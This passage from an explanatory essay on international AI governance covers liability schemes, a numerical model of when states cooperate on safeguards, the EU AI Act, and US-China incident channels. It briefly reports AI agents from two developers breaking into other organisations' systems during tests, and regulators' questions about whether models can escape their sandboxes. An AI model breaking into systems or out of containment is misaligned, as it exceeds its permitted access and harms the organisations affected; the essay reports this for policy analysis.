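Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI system often has no single obvious operator. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may sell the finished product. Tran notes that the smaller of these companies might be unable to pay. Making the original developer pay for everything would be simpler, but it might seem unfair if another company had removed the safeguards. Important countries might also stay out of an AI liability convention, as China has stayed out of the nuclear liability conventions.

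Vaccine injury schemes are another possible model. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people for serious side effects without requiring them to prove fault, even in places where the courts barely functioned. A similar scheme for AI would help victims in poorer countries. But governments had a strong reason to support vaccination because it protects the public. Tran is more doubtful about using public money for AI, since taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits.

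A fund financed by AI companies would avoid that objection. Its members would still have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and whether the hospital could claim if the criminal had used a model to write only part of the ransomware.

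## When does harm abroad give states a reason to cooperate?

Harm abroad gives states a reason to cooperate when the country that could prevent it won't do so alone, and when the benefits of preventing it outweigh the drawbacks of cooperating. The kind of cooperation that would help depends on why that country hasn't acted. A government that underestimates the danger to its own citizens needs better evidence, but evidence alone is unlikely to persuade one that already knows most of the victims live elsewhere.

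### A worked example

Suppose a country's AI companies could adopt a safeguard that makes their models less useful to fraud gangs. In illustrative numbers, the safeguard would cost the country 6 and avert harm worth 4 at home and 9 in a second country. If the government counts only the effects at home, requiring the safeguard is a net loss of 2, so it does nothing. But the two countries together would gain 7, because the safeguard would avert harm worth 13 at a cost of 6.

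A bargain is therefore possible. If the affected state paid 3, the state of origin would be 1 better off and the affected state 6 better off. Any payment between 2 and 9 would benefit both.

The payment can be technical help instead of money. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation in the early 1960s. Americans had an obvious interest in the safety of Soviet weapons. In the numerical example, technical help that cut the cost of the safeguard from 6 to 3 would lead the state of origin to adopt it out of self-interest.

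Paying a country to stop causing harm also rewards it for carelessness, and others might delay their own safeguards in the hope of a similar offer. The affected state could instead threaten a fine or a ban that would cost the state of origin more than 2. This fits better with the no-harm rule, which already requires states to take reasonable care. Either method is harder to organise when there are many victims. If nine countries each lose 1, none will pay enough alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

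Now suppose the safeguard averts harm of 7 at home, but the government thinks the figure is 4. Once it learns the true figure, it will act alone because it gains 1, and the second country will get its benefit of 9 without contributing. In this case, a shared scientific assessment can be enough to get the safeguard adopted. But better evidence can also give a government a reason to drop the safeguard, if it believed the figure was 7 and learns that it is 4.

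Rivalry can also keep a state from adopting a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard still averts harm worth 7 at home, but costs 6 if a rival country adopts it too and 10 if the rival doesn't, because customers switch to the rival's less restricted models. The state of origin gains 1 if the rival adopts the safeguard and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it should go ahead only if it is more than 75% confident that the rival will adopt it. The rival may be making the same calculation. Both countries could then want the safeguard and still go without it, unless each can check what the other is doing.

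| Case | Harm averted at home | Cost | Net gain at home | Net gain including the affected state | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the harm is abroad | 4 | 6 | −2 | 7 | Payment or pressure |
| Government underestimates harm at home | 7 | 6 | 1 | 10 | Shared assessment |
| Rival adopts the safeguard too | 7 | 6 | 1 | 10 | Verified commitments |
| Rival does not adopt it | 7 | 10 | −3 | 6 | Verified commitments, or a payment of more than 3 |

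Verification would not help in the first case, where the state of origin loses 2 even if everybody complies. It would also be unnecessary if the safeguard prevented more than 10 in harm at home, since the government would then adopt it whatever its rival did. Real governments don't have figures like these, and they may disagree about which case they are in. A government that says it is waiting for its rival might not care much about victims abroad.

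### Which AI issues need international rules?

The main attempt to answer this is *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the premise that cooperation is costly and that many AI issues don't need it. The researchers looked for four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- cross-border externalities, such as the harm of 9 in the example;
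- regulatory arbitrage, when companies move to countries with weaker rules;
- uneven governance capacity, when some governments lack the means to manage a risk themselves;
- interoperability, the need for different countries' rules and technical systems to work together.

Harm abroad is only one reason for states to cooperate. They might want compatible standards even if nobody abroad gets hurt, just as travellers would like every country to use the same plug sockets.

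Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international rules in five of them: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (ways to trace where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that collaborated on the study, recommends governing these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

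The result for bias makes sense, because a government can usually ban a discriminatory hiring tool in its own country without anyone's help. The result for chips is more surprising, given how often the United States and China argue about them. A possible explanation is that a country that controls the supply gains more by keeping that control than by agreeing to share it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the same four problems, but Stephen Clare worked on both publications, so this is not independent confirmation. The report also lists drawbacks of coordination. An agreement restricts what each country can decide for itself and makes it harder to adapt rules to local conditions. It reduces experimentation, so governments learn less about which rules work. Negotiations can also take a long time when countries have different priorities and values.

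In the first case above, the two countries stand to gain 7 from cooperating, so an agreement would leave them worse off if the delay and lost freedom it caused outweighed that gain. The argument about experimentation is strongest for detailed safety requirements, because nobody knows yet which ones work best. It is much weaker for incident monitoring, because thirty countries can use the same definition of an incident and still try thirty different ways of preventing one. Delay is a more general problem, because the best AI systems improve from month to month and major legislation takes years.

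Countries also have options between one global regulator and no cooperation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) treats centralisation as a matter of degree and points out that trade rules are mostly under the World Trade Organization, while environmental agreements are much more scattered.

### Can national law do the job instead?

A government can put pressure on foreign companies that want access to its market, even without a treaty. *AI regulation* describes a simple model in which a government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply or try to avoid the rules through regulatory arbitrage. If they try to avoid the rules, the government can tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders.

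The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The first serious test came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question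 was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. It could open proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. If they hadn't, the EU would be using its law to police American companies over harm elsewhere, which the American government might well resent.

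The Commission may not have the power to punish the companies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the breaches fall outside it because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is reasonable because companies shouldn't need a regulator's approval for every experiment, but it is harder to justify when an experiment reaches somebody else's computers. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate a model on sale in Paris but has little power over a more dangerous prototype that the same company is testing in California.

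The EU's influence also depends on companies wanting to do business there. A developer could stay out of the European market or comply only for European users, much as X disabled some of Grok's features by location. People elsewhere benefit from the EU's rules mainly when a company finds it easier to change its model for everyone.

Even so, the EU example is a problem for the claim in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that "the only way to effectively control" a cross-border externality is to coordinate regulation as widely as the externality reaches. In the worked example, one affected state could solve the problem alone if it could impose a penalty of more than 2. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative used similar reasoning in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, which argued that a British law would need international scope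 because developers are scattered around the world and their models' effects cross borders easily.

Smaller states would find this much harder. Suppose that access to a small country's market is worth 0.5 to the state of origin, which would lose 2 on balance from the safeguard. One such country's threat to ban the model wouldn't offset that loss, but five acting together could take away 2.5. These countries would also lose a useful product if the company refused to comply and they carried out the ban. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

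Governments can also regulate AI through the computing power on their territory, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins discuss in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. A country that hosts data centres can set conditions for using them. But more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, and Africa and South America have almost none. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Marwala (2026) warns of a world in which some countries and companies control the technology and the rest follow rules set by others. EU law could also protect people in those other countries, but they would have no vote on it. A regional bloc would give small states more influence, although its members would first have to agree among themselves.

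### Can rivals cooperate?

The third case in the example is a practical worry. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. It reports that Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI, but said that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Amodei is concerned that a safeguard is a greater disadvantage if the rival doesn't adopt it, while Altman implies that some safeguards are worth having anyway.

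Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for countries that cooperate with a rival on AI safety research. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets, for example if researchers have to describe a power grid's weaknesses to estimate the risk of a cyberattack. The rival could also use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

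Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of research and judged verification and shared protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim that a country has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, so inspectors don't need to discover anything else. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a rival might sabotage the checking software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying people to find flaws.

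Protocols are safer mainly because they record what everyone already knows. Countries could agree on how to report an incident without revealing how their best models work, although they might still try to write the rules in their own favour.

Dennis and colleagues list model evaluations as a strong case for international rules, but evaluations are also among the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. These findings are compatible because Britain and the United States can test models together, and both could gain a lot from it, but neither would want to show China a detailed test for biological weapons knowledge. Incident monitoring and risk management look promising both as subjects for international rules and as areas where rivals could cooperate.

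The United States and China have started by agreeing to communicate about AI incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a channel for this and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government used "AI".

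Neither passage commits the countries to a particular safeguard, a limit on development or inspections. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit gave the countries a way to share information, which can help when a government that receives a warning has its own reasons to act. But it did little for a government that would adopt a safeguard only if it could be sure the other would too.

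Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but it is a weak source for such an important claim. In the same week, the United States moved to tighten its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

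### When does an incident need an international response?

By mid-November, the United States and China had not made clear how serious an incident must be to justify an alert, or said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold, one country might stay silent about an event that the other considers an emergency.

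*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a set of risk categories that all countries would recognise, modelled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The nuclear scale has seven levels, from an anomaly to a major accident such as Chernobyl. It also covers events in which safety measures failed but nobody was hurt. An AI version could therefore include a test in which an agent attempted an attack and did no damage.

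Severity is a poor guide to whether other countries need to respond. A faulty hospital system might kill twenty people in one country and require no help from abroad. The theft of a powerful model's weights might not have hurt anyone yet, but every government would want to know at once. A better threshold would also depend on whether the harm could spread and whether another country could reduce it if warned in time. Governments would often have to make that judgment when they know little about what happened.

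A low threshold for reporting incidents has risks. An alert about a security flaw could help a rival exploit it before it is fixed, and a government that receives dozens of trivial alerts may miss an important one. Bucknall and colleagues say any reporting protocol should specify the type and size of incident countries must report, what information they share, and with whom. A country could give the affected state the details it needs to defend itself and publish a fuller account later.

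Some researchers want a threshold that applies before anything goes wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would include the authority to pause AI development if the risks became unacceptable. A country would lose far more by pausing than by issuing a warning, especially if its rival kept going. The United States and China would each need a way to confirm that the other had stopped, but methods for verifying how much computing power a country uses are still at an early stage.
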